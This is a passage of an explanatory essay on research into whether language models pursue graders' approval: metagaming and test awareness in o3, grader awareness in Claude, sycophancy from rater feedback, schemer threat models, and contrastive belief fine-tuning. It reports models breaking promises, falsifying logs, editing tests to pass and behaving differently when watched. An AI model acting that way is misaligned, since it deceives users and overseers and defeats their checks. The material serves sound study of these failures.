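The models' explanations also give little support to the idea that Llama contributed for the others' sake. In one example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its payoff where nobody could punish it. Llama wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff, and that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded or punished it. The first of Llama's reasons is a mistake, since each token contributed returns less than one token to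 the contributor. The second is about how observers might affect Llama's own payoff. A model's explanation may not, however, reflect what produced its choice.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute that reasoning makes models inherently selfish. They tested eight language models in several games. In one, a donation game, no pair meets twice, but recipients can gossip about donors, so a good reputation may bring help later. Reasoning models cooperated when it benefited them and refused when refusing was the best strategy, while chat models often cooperated even when it was a poor strategy.

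The setup limits that conclusion because the system prompt gave every agent a self-interested objective, such as maximising its long-term individual utility. The experiment therefore measures how well a model pursues a selfish goal once it has one. The investor in the first section behaves the same way, cooperating only when it is profitable. The result shows that reasoning models don't automatically refuse to help, and it fits the earlier findings, since refusing always earns the most in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

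Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal out of their prompts, and it remains unexplained why models such as o1-mini still pursue their own payoff. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with correct answers, so a reasoning model may treat a table of payoffs as a textbook exercise whose answer is the selfish equilibrium. Researchers could test this by telling the models to maximise the group's total payoff. If reasoning mainly makes a model better at pursuing whatever goal it takes the game to have, more reasoning should then increase cooperation.

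### How much a prompt can change

A prompt affects a model only while it is in its context, whereas training changes the model's weights and can override a conflicting prompt. In every round, Tennant and colleagues asked in the prompt which action would achieve the highest possible score in points. The model trained on both players' total points kept cooperating, although defecting would have earned it one more point in that round.

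Prompting can also be less effective than training. When Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to reciprocate, it behaved much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items. In Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment, switching from a collusive to a competitive prompt changed GPT-4o's prices the most and the moral model's the least, so fine-tuning had made behaviour depend less on the prompt's wording.

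A model's behaviour in one version of a game is weak evidence of its preferences. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the size of the payoffs affects how much models cooperate. In a single-round game, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which action earns the most, so a selfish agent would act the same way. An altruist that values each of its partner's points at a fixed fraction of its own would also act the same way.

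*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) covers a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from late 2025. Two players take turns choosing whether to take a shared pot or pass, and in games of this kind the pot usually grows with each pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75 percent. If nobody takes, the players get half each in one version and nothing in the other. Behaviour varied more between models than between versions of the game or types of prompt, and GPT-5.1 was the only cooperative model. It always passed in the equal-split version, but in the other version it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game.

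GPT-5.1 shows that newer models are not always greedier, but its passing may not have been generous. If the pot grows by more than half on the final pass, half of the larger pot is worth more than 75 percent of the smaller one, so a selfish player would pass too. A selfish player would also take when the alternative was nothing, as GPT-5.1 did. A clearer test would keep the equal split but stop the pot from growing, so that a player who passed at the last step would give up a quarter of the pot for the partner's benefit.

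## Language models trained on a grader's judgement

Developers train most commercial language models on graders' scores rather than game payoffs. They give the model a task, such as answering a question, solving a maths problem or writing a program, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or another language model with a list of criteria. The model is still trained to maximise its own score, but that score is a judgement of its work, so it can score higher by learning what the grader scores highly.

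Suppose that the answer a user would want gets full marks, a score of 1, on 95 percent of tasks. On the other 5 percent, a flawed grader gives it 0 and rewards a different answer. A model that always aims for what the user wants averages 0.95. A model that tries to predict which answer the grader will reward averages a, the share of tasks on which it predicts correctly, so training favours predicting the grader only when a is above 0.95. A weak model therefore scores higher by doing the task, while a stronger model, or one with worse graders, may score higher by thinking about how the grader works.

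Thinking about the grader also helps across different tasks. A trick that passes one kind of programming test is useless in a history essay, but predicting what will score well is useful in both. This can help even when every grader is perfect. For example, a request for a short summary doesn't specify the length, and a good guess about what the grader expects is usually a good guess about what the user wants. The reward then can't distinguish a model that aims to help the user from one that aims for a high score, just as it couldn't distinguish the four helpers in the first section.

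### Human raters and flattery

To train a model on human judgement, developers usually show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

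Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If raters choose A 60 percent of the time, the formula puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 above B's. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with their opinion this often when both answers are equally accurate, and that agreement and accuracy add to the score separately. If raters can check the facts and pick the more accurate answer 70 percent of the time, accuracy adds 0.85, so a model scores higher by correcting a rater's mistake than by agreeing with it. If the facts are hard to check and raters pick the more accurate answer only 55 percent of the time, accuracy adds 0.20, so agreeing with the mistake scores higher, even if no rater wants flattery.

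In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A flattering model may have an observer-focused motive, or it may just have a habit of agreeing with people. With someone who dislikes flattery, a model that wants that person's approval should become blunter, while one with only the habit should keep flattering. Some users of recent Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, report something like the habit. The model agrees that a phrase annoys them, correctly explains why, and then uses it again. These reports are anecdotal and concern style more than flattery, but a model trying to please the user would presumably stop using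 the phrase.

Testing for flattery has become harder because models can recognise the tests. Fortune (2025) reported an example from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's technical report on the model. Evaluators used a test they called "somewhat clumsy" to check whether the model would tell people what suited their politics. The model replied that it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. A low flattery score on such a test may not show how the model treats people it takes for ordinary users.

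### Telling a model who is watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tried to measure directly whether an audience changes how a model writes. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. The prompt included a notice about who was observing them. They used five versions of the notice, with 20 debates for each.

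The main measure was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table shows its rise from the first round to the last, along with the average message length.

| What the notice described | Rise in lexical variety | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers observing and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Observation and evaluation, with no institution named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
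| An automated AI auditor and no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| No observation at all | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| An audience of researchers who were not monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The notice seems to have had some effect on lexical variety (p = 0.031 in a test across all five conditions). After correction for the number of comparisons, the only clear difference was between evaluation by university researchers and the passive audience. The difference between observed and unobserved debates, which is the comparison most relevant to the paper's title, was not statistically significant. There was much stronger evidence of an effect on message length, but messages to the passive audience were only about 3 percent longer than those in the other conditions.

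Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones, but the difference is less than 3 percentage points and isn't significant either. Their paper describes the automated condition in two incompatible ways, once as strict monitoring by an AI and once as a rewording of the unmonitored condition, so it is unclear what the models read. They also compare two runs of the other four conditions, and in three of these the averages match to a tenth of a percentage point. Debates that vary this much would rarely produce such a close match by chance, so the match is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

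A more reliable difference in word choice would still be weak evidence about the models' motives. Nobody scored the debates in a way that could affect the models, and a notice about strict evaluation may simply prompt the formal style that people use for evaluators. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo do not claim that the models intended anything, and they acknowledge that the topic of AI consciousness may have exaggerated the effect, since the models were debating their own nature.

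### What automated grading did to o3

Developers use automated graders for much of the reinforcement learning that improves a model's skills, such as maths and programming. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how this training changed the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

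The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. It can do this without believing that it is being tested, and it may be wrong about what the grader rewards. If the task description fully explains the scoring, reasoning about that explanation doesn't count as metagaming.

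Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of training that aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They ran safety tests on copies of the model saved at different points in this stretch, such as giving it a log it could falsify or an impossible programming task it could claim to have finished. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that this might be a safety test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The training contained no such tests, so it had never rewarded the model for spotting one. The model never mentioned safety tests on difficult engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both those tasks and the safety tests.

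The model apparently became more inclined to bring up the subject of testing, but it doesn't seem to have become better at recognising tests. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period.

Using the log test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of cases with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per case stayed about the same. The rise therefore does not seem to be due to the model reasoning at greater length and so mentioning more of everything.

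Another comparison shows that the reasoning depended on what was at stake. In one version of a test, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. A fixed verbal habit would probably have appeared in both. However, the model may also have reasoned more in the first version because a test that punishes good answers is unusual.

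The model's behaviour did not consistently improve or worsen as it metagamed more. In many of the safety tests, it misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start, or more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous character, and it rarely managed to cheat on its training tasks.

### After safety training

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table compares the model at the end of capabilities training with the released version on three of the tests.

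| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Safety training evidently did not remove metagaming, and on the test that punishes high scores, both metagaming and misbehaviour rose. The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which. They point out that a model could get through safety training by revising its guess about what the grader rewards, without coming to care about the user or OpenAI's rules for its models.

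Stated metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, its programming tool, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The figures come from different models and count different things. Both include only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so they leave out anything the monitor missed or the model didn't write down.

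Even a low rate could matter if it shows what good behaviour depends on. A model that follows its instructions only because someone may be checking, like the approval-seeker in the first section, would behave well wherever it expects monitoring. Its record there would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic has studied the same tendency, which it calls grader awareness. In April 2026, it examined training transcripts from its Claude Mythos Preview model for grader awareness that the model did not put into words. Researchers look for such awareness by examining the activity inside a model's neural network as well as the text it writes.

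Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would score. Anthropic found only modest effects on the model's behaviour but considered the trend worth watching. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model reasoned about grading at a significant rate and didn't always express this reasoning.

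Anthropic also found that grader awareness increased during training, as it had in o3, and was more common in some groups of programming tasks than in others. It was lower in conditions of ordinary use, where a model usually has no grader to think about. This pattern suggests that the awareness depends on the situation.

Anthropic then used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, to suppress grader awareness. This changed how the model communicated in programming tasks. This is stronger evidence than a count of remarks about graders, because it indicates that the awareness affects what the model does. But the result concerns communication style, and a model can write with a grader in mind without being willing to harm anyone for a better score.

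The evaluators in such assessments are largely Claude models. If they share the blind spots of the model they are evaluating, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluators.

### Metagaming as ordinary task reasoning

Doing a piece of work well often involves thinking about how someone will judge it. A web designer whose client asks for an accessible site will wonder which standards the client has in mind. One criticism of the o3 study is that the line between the inside and the outside of a task's story depends only on what the task's author intended. Two people could write the same prompt, one expecting the model to think about the scoring and the other hoping that it won't. To tell which was intended, the model has to think about the author, who is outside the story. If this criticism is right, the rate of metagaming partly measures how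 vague the prompts are.

The main example in this criticism is a transcript in which o3, before its safety training, answers a question from a benchmark on models' knowledge of their own situation. The model has to say whether a passage of text is part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It thinks at length about who wrote the question and tries to remember which dataset the question is from. It is hard to see how anybody could answer such a question without doing something similar.

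One reply to the criticism is that this transcript was included to illustrate how hard the reasoning can be to classify, and wasn't typical. The criticism fits less well with another transcript, in which the instructions tell the model not to use code for its calculations. The model considers using code anyway, reasons that someone may inspect what it did, and decides to obey. The instruction was already clear, so the thought of an inspector served only as a reason to comply and did not help the model understand the task.

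Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is useful in many kinds of task and does no harm in itself, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The criticism does show that the overall rates are a poor measure of motive. Metagaming appears in 58 percent of cases on an impossible programming task, but much of it may come from a model trying to work out what anyone could want from such a task.

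### Is the score a goal?

Some transcripts read as if the score were the goal. In one, the model writes about maximising its final reward and adds that "we only care about grade for this conversation". After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their interest in scoring evidently drove a long and elaborate effort, but that doesn't show that they wanted a high score for its own sake.

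A model that pursued a score in every situation would also be a poor assistant, because it would keep searching for hidden marking schemes in conversations that have none. Many daily users see little or no cheating, even from models that cheat often in formal tests. One explanation is that a model pursues the score when a task looks like it will be graded, and otherwise behaves like the helpful assistant it also learned to be. The low rates of metagaming in ordinary use are consistent with this.

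The explanation may need changing, because some heavy users report frequent cheating in everyday programming work. Their agents tend to run for hours unsupervised, much as models do in training, while most people give feedback every few minutes. The length of the run and the lack of supervision may therefore matter more than whether there is a grader. Researchers could separate these causes by giving a model the same task in long and short runs, each with and without a visible score.

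A model may consider its grader and then ignore it, so what it writes about the grader can't establish whether the grader affects its behaviour. An earlier study of the released o3 provided better evidence, finding that recognising a safety test affected how often the model misbehaved. Researchers have since gone further by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and measuring whether its behaviour changes to match.

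### Reward now or reward later

If a model does pursue reward, its choices can depend on which episodes' reward it cares about. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the score. Suppose that a model could give up 1 point in the current episode so that copies of itself earn half a point more in each of four later episodes. A model that wants reward only in the current episode will refuse because it would lose 1 point, while a model that wants reward for all its copies will accept because the total would rise by 1 point.

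The second model is probably more dangerous because it has a reason to help other copies of itself, and to hide its motives so that developers keep using it. It resembles what safety researchers call a schemer, a model that seeks high scores in training to serve some later aim. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from staying in use, so developers have a better chance of catching it.

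Training could favour a model that cares only about its score in the current episode, or one that also cares about other episodes. If episodes affect one another, as when several copies work on the same program and each gets its own score, a model that helps the others at its own expense scores lower, so training discourages it from helping. Thinking about later episodes also takes effort away from the current one. But if episodes are isolated, caring about later ones lowers the model's score little or not at all, and training may leave that concern in place. Human writing usually treats an AI model as one character with one name, and developers try to give their models a stable identity, so a model may start out thinking of all its copies as itself. It might also learn to protect its wider aims by acting as if it cared only about the current score.

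By one tentative estimate, a near-future model that pursues reward has a 55 percent chance of caring only about the current episode. It has a 25 percent chance of caring about later episodes and hiding this during training, and a 20 percent chance of caring about later episodes without hiding it. The estimate is based on judgement rather than measurement.

It is hard to tell these types apart by reading a model's reasoning, since a schemer may think about reward as often as a model that wants reward for its own sake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave a version of o3 from before safety training a clear instruction and a hint that the grader would reward something else. The model sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that people would read its reasoning if it did.

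Some have taken this as a sign that the model cared only about the current score, because a schemer would have behaved well to avoid discovery. But the model sometimes convinced itself that the warning was a bluff. It also hadn't been through safety training yet, so it may not have learned that there was anything to hide.

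## Testing whether language models follow the grader or the developer

A model that serves its developer and one that only pursues a good score behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Reading their reasoning does not reliably distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished models that follow the grader from those that follow the developer by changing what the models believe. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that scores well without considering its grader is not a reward-seeker. A model may seek reward in programming tasks but not in conversation, so a measurement applies only to the kinds of task it covers.

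Their approach matches the last of the five changes in the first section, in which an agent comes to believe that observers favour something else.

### Why telling the model is not enough

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short programming problems. They added a note that the grader rewarded one coding style and another party, such as the user, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the two preferences. The o3 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) tended to follow the grader, but the results were unstable.

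With GPT-5.5, for example, placing the note in the user's message produced gaps of 19 and 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Adding a short label that mentioned a "subtle bug" to the start of the message changed the gaps to −9 and −5. In some transcripts, the model suspected a trap and deliberately chose against the stated grader. Such a model may still be seeking approval from whoever it thinks is really running the test.

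Højmark and colleagues expected o3 to become more responsive to its grader during training, but the prompts did not show this either. They attribute the result mainly to the late checkpoint reasoning more often about tests, and add that it had become worse at following instructions in general. GPT-5.5's reversal is a good reason to distrust these prompts, whatever answer one expects. Rejecting them just because the o3 result was unexpected would be circular.

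### Planting a belief

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They first described an imaginary world in which the target belief was true. A language model extracted facts from this description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and news articles. They then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as it had originally learned from human writing.

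One document is a script for a programming video in which solutions written in a certain style pass 96 percent of the grader's quality checks. Another is a transcript of a company meeting in which a speaker quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling double quotation marks a commitment and not just a style choice. When the model later writes code, the prompt doesn't mention these preferences, so the model has no stated conflict to recognise as a test.

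The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers. If they had also described AI models adopting the preferred style, the model under study might simply have copied those models.

The main experiments used three choices in the programming language Python:

- building a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a loop;
- writing text in single or double quotation marks;
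- catching errors so that the program can continue, or letting it fail immediately.

Højmark and colleagues chose these because neither option is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason to switch except to suit somebody's preference. Besides the grader, the documents covered the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership as the developer, and an invented European Union law. The law served as a control because a model writing code has little reason to think about it.

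### Why a single belief is ambiguous

Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be doing so to get a higher score, or it may have inferred that users also like comprehensions, since developers presumably design graders to reward what users want. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer.

In early experiments, researchers trained models to please different known parties, but the measurement could not recover whom each model was trying to please. The models all shifted their behavior by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a European regulation that required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

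To solve this problem, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, and a second copy to believe the reverse. A model can then no longer please the developer by doing what the grader likes. They also matched the documents about the grader and the developer in number and length, so that neither got more coverage in training.

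In a shorter account on OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they give the measure in its simplest form:

grader gap = R₁ − R₂

Here R₁ is how often the feature appears when the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't, and R₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed.

A simplified model shows what the gap measures. Suppose a model follows the grader in a share g of its answers and the developer in a share d. In the rest, it ignores both and uses the feature at its usual rate u. Then

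R₁ = g + (1 − g − d)u

R₂ = d + (1 − g − d)u

and the gap is g − d. The usual rate cancels out, so it doesn't matter if a model already liked comprehensions. The gap is positive for a model that mostly follows the grader and negative for one that mostly follows the developer. But a gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model may follow both equally often or ignore both.

Most of the results use log-odds instead of this simple difference:

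Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A rate already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move, so the same change in percentage points is larger there on the log-odds scale. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds about 0.4, while going from 89 to 99 percent adds 2.5. Log-odds are infinite when a feature appears in every answer or in none, so Højmark and colleagues estimate each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of answers with the feature and n is the total number of answers.

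### A promise that depends on the grader

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. Højmark and colleagues gave one copy of the model the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and gave a second copy the reverse belief. Both copies then got a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

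The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from the capabilities training described in the previous section. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
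| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the calculation is

Δ = ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2

Believing that the grader rewarded completion therefore multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 68 and the early checkpoint's by about 2. In the simplified model above, the late checkpoint followed the grader in 78 to 87 percent of runs and the leadership in at most 9 percent.

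The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought would score well. After reading documents that led it to believe the grader rewards completion, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any, perhaps because it already expected its grader to reward finished tasks. Believing the opposite made it keep its word in 91 percent of runs, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done.

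After the training, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make honesty more salient, regardless of who is said to want it. Another advantage of comparing the two copies is that an effect equal in both doesn't contribute to the gap between them.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, even when the task gets done. It considers admitting that it can't finish, works out that the unit tests would then fail, and decides to make the promise and break it. This shows that the model could recall what the developer wanted and still choose to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

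The promise task resembles the situations in the documents, so Højmark and colleagues also used the test in which a model can falsify a regulatory log. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Both honesty tests set the grader only against the leadership, so they can't show whether the late checkpoint had also become more responsive to what other parties wanted.

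### Models with a known answer

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that Piche and colleagues used as an opponent, to check that the method identifies whom a model is trying to please. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they already knew the correct answer for each.

The training examples came from tasks in which the three parties wanted different things. The researchers instructed gpt-oss-120b to favour one party, kept the runs in which it did, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal rather than an instruction. They fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each party on these rewritten runs. When asked directly whom it aimed to please, the grader version named the grader 99 percent of the time, the leadership version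 named the leadership 94 percent, and the user version named users 82 percent.

On short Python problems, contrastive fine-tuning correctly identified the favoured party for all three versions. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the grader version's gap for list comprehensions was 81 points in the grader's favour. The leadership version favoured the leadership over the grader, so the method doesn't always point to the grader.

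It was less successful with the user version. On three other programming evaluations, this model's average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues argue that the model is the cause. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, OpenAI had trained it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, and the user version had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the other versions had learned theirs. The user version still moved towards users on all four evaluations, compared with the original.

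This explanation is plausible, but Højmark and colleagues proposed it after seeing the result. The failure also affects how to read other gaps, because a model that somewhat favours users can still get a score in the grader's favour. The method is therefore better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at showing whom a single version favours.

The validation is also easier than the real problem. A model may learn a shallow pattern from a few thousand examples of openly pleasing one party, and a preference that develops over a long period of reinforcement learning may be harder to detect.

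### How the gap changed during o3's training

For the coding styles, Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints. They paired the grader, users, leadership and European law in all six possible ways. Each pair had three style choices, with two directions for each choice, so they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

They tested these models on 14 programming evaluations. Four, including the promise task, came from the validation. The other ten placed a small programming task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor. The style comparisons considered only the style of the code, not whether the model behaved well.

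On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party opposed the grader. Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability of an increase at essentially 1 for all three pairs that included the grader. For the three pairs without the grader, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, and the changes were smaller.

The increase was strong on the short Python problems and the promise task, but less clear elsewhere. On the ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was 0.17, so it more likely shrank. On the longer programming exercises, the probabilities of an increase for the grader pairs ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

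These probabilities account for chance variation in the models' answers but not in the fine-tuning, because the researchers fine-tuned each setting only once. They did repeat one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, and the rate of list comprehensions was between 82 and 86 percent each time. The narrow range is reassuring, but any two of the five runs shared more than 80 percent of their documents, and independently written documents might have produced more variation.

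Højmark and colleagues conclude that the change was specific to the grader and not a general shift in how the model treats authorities. The flat results for the other pairs don't quite establish this. Suppose the early checkpoint follows the grader in 20 percent of answers, users in 2 percent and the leadership in 2 percent. If training then tripled its responsiveness to everyone, the shares would become 60, 6 and 6 percent. The gap between the grader and users would grow from 18 points to 54, while the gap between users and the leadership would stay at zero. The late checkpoint would still be more responsive to its grader, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking, but the grader's influence relative to the other two would be unchanged.

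Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. All four checkpoints answered almost perfectly when the researchers asked directly about the grader's preferences, but the late one mentioned the planted preferences more often while writing code. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pair, when the researchers compared only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. But this comparison kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten dilemma tasks, so it rests on few cases. The gap also grew when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they used percentages instead of log-odds.

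On the four original evaluations, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, which almost never came up. In many of these answers, the late checkpoint may have followed the grader because it never considered the developer's wishes, not because it rejected them. Either way, its beliefs about the grader affected what it did. But the style results are weaker evidence of disloyalty to the developer than the transcript in which the model remembered both sides and broke its promise.

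### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more models to test, one a version of gpt-oss-120b and the other of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had trained both on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to pass by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues did not take part in that training, so they could not have shaped the models to suit their method.

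The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions on short Python problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Trained version that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

A model might cheat without seeking reward. It could learn to skip difficult tests as a routine, as the habitual helper learned to help, without considering what the grader wants. The planted documents never mentioned Redwood's tests or how to cheat on them, so a model with only this routine would have no reason to change its coding style. The gap grew, which suggests that these models had learned something broader about satisfying graders.

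Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi, which fits gpt-oss-120b's larger increase. Kimi may also have responded less because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which have no obvious authority over it. On the promise task, Kimi's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain, partly because it almost never used one of the three styles there.

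This comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than the one between o3's checkpoints. The original and cheating versions of each model were given the same documents and differed mainly in Redwood's training, while o3 also became more capable and reasoned differently between its early and late checkpoints. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b is also notable because it is a finished model that OpenAI released to the public. The o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, so their results don't describe the o3 that people used.

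### Did the models believe the documents?

The method depends on the model treating invented claims as true. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt, using other language models as a first filter. They found only one in which a model considered that the planted information might be a distraction. That is encouraging, but a model can doubt the claims without saying so in its answer.

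A model may also learn a planted fact and fail to use it. When the documents set the European law against the leadership, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership answered only 27 percent of questions about the law's preference correctly. When the researchers trained it on the law's documents alone, it answered all of them correctly. In some wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's. More often it mixed them up. Højmark and colleagues see this as the model's loyalty affecting its answers, not a failure to learn. Even so, the conflict the method creates can make one of the two beliefs harder to recall.

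The documents might also be more convincing for one party than for another. It is easier to believe that an automated grader checks quotation marks than that a company's leadership has strong feelings about them. This difference in believability could inflate every gap in the grader's favour, but it would explain the increase over o3's training only if it grew too. When asked to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores than the early one for all four parties, with no sign of an advantage for the grader. Højmark and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is reading may not reflect how strongly it would believe the document after training on it.

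*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) gives another reason for caution about planted beliefs. It describes a failed attempt to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on tasks starts to misbehave more widely. Before learning to cheat, Llama-3.3-70B was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents meant to teach it that such cheating is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. That was roughly ten times as much synthetic text as Højmark and colleagues used for each of their open models.

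The experiment used a different model and a different belief, so it doesn't contradict the results for o3. If planted beliefs are often shallow, the main risk for contrastive fine-tuning is a false negative, because a model might ignore the documents and appear indifferent to its grader. The late checkpoint's large gap is harder to explain this way, since a belief with no influence could not have changed the rate of broken promises from 9 to 87 percent.

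More capable models may eventually recognise such documents as an attempt to change their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, so a small gap in an unfamiliar model could just mean the documents suited it poorly. Their tasks were mostly short programming problems, rather than the long, loosely supervised projects where a developer would most want to know whom a model is serving.

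No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The documents are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on open models, but only OpenAI can provide checkpoints from o3's training. The finding that the gap grows during ordinary capabilities training comes from a single training run, and testing it elsewhere would require checkpoints from other developers.

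### Approval as a means or an end

Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. As long as the grader's verdict has consequences, a model that values a high score for its own sake and a schemer that values it as a means to another goal will both do what they believe the grader rewards.

Other motives could explain the same behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model's goal might be to have each action reinforced, or to be deployed regardless of its reward. Either model could have a large grader gap if it believed that pleasing the grader served its goal.

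The first section's final round suggests how to adapt the method. Researchers could also make both copies believe that a grader will score the answers but that nobody will use the scores for training or for any decision about the model. A model that wants high scores for their own sake should still follow the grader, while one that wants them only for their consequences should stop. A model that follows the grader out of habit would also continue, so the test could more easily rule out a purely instrumental motive than show that the model values the scores themselves.

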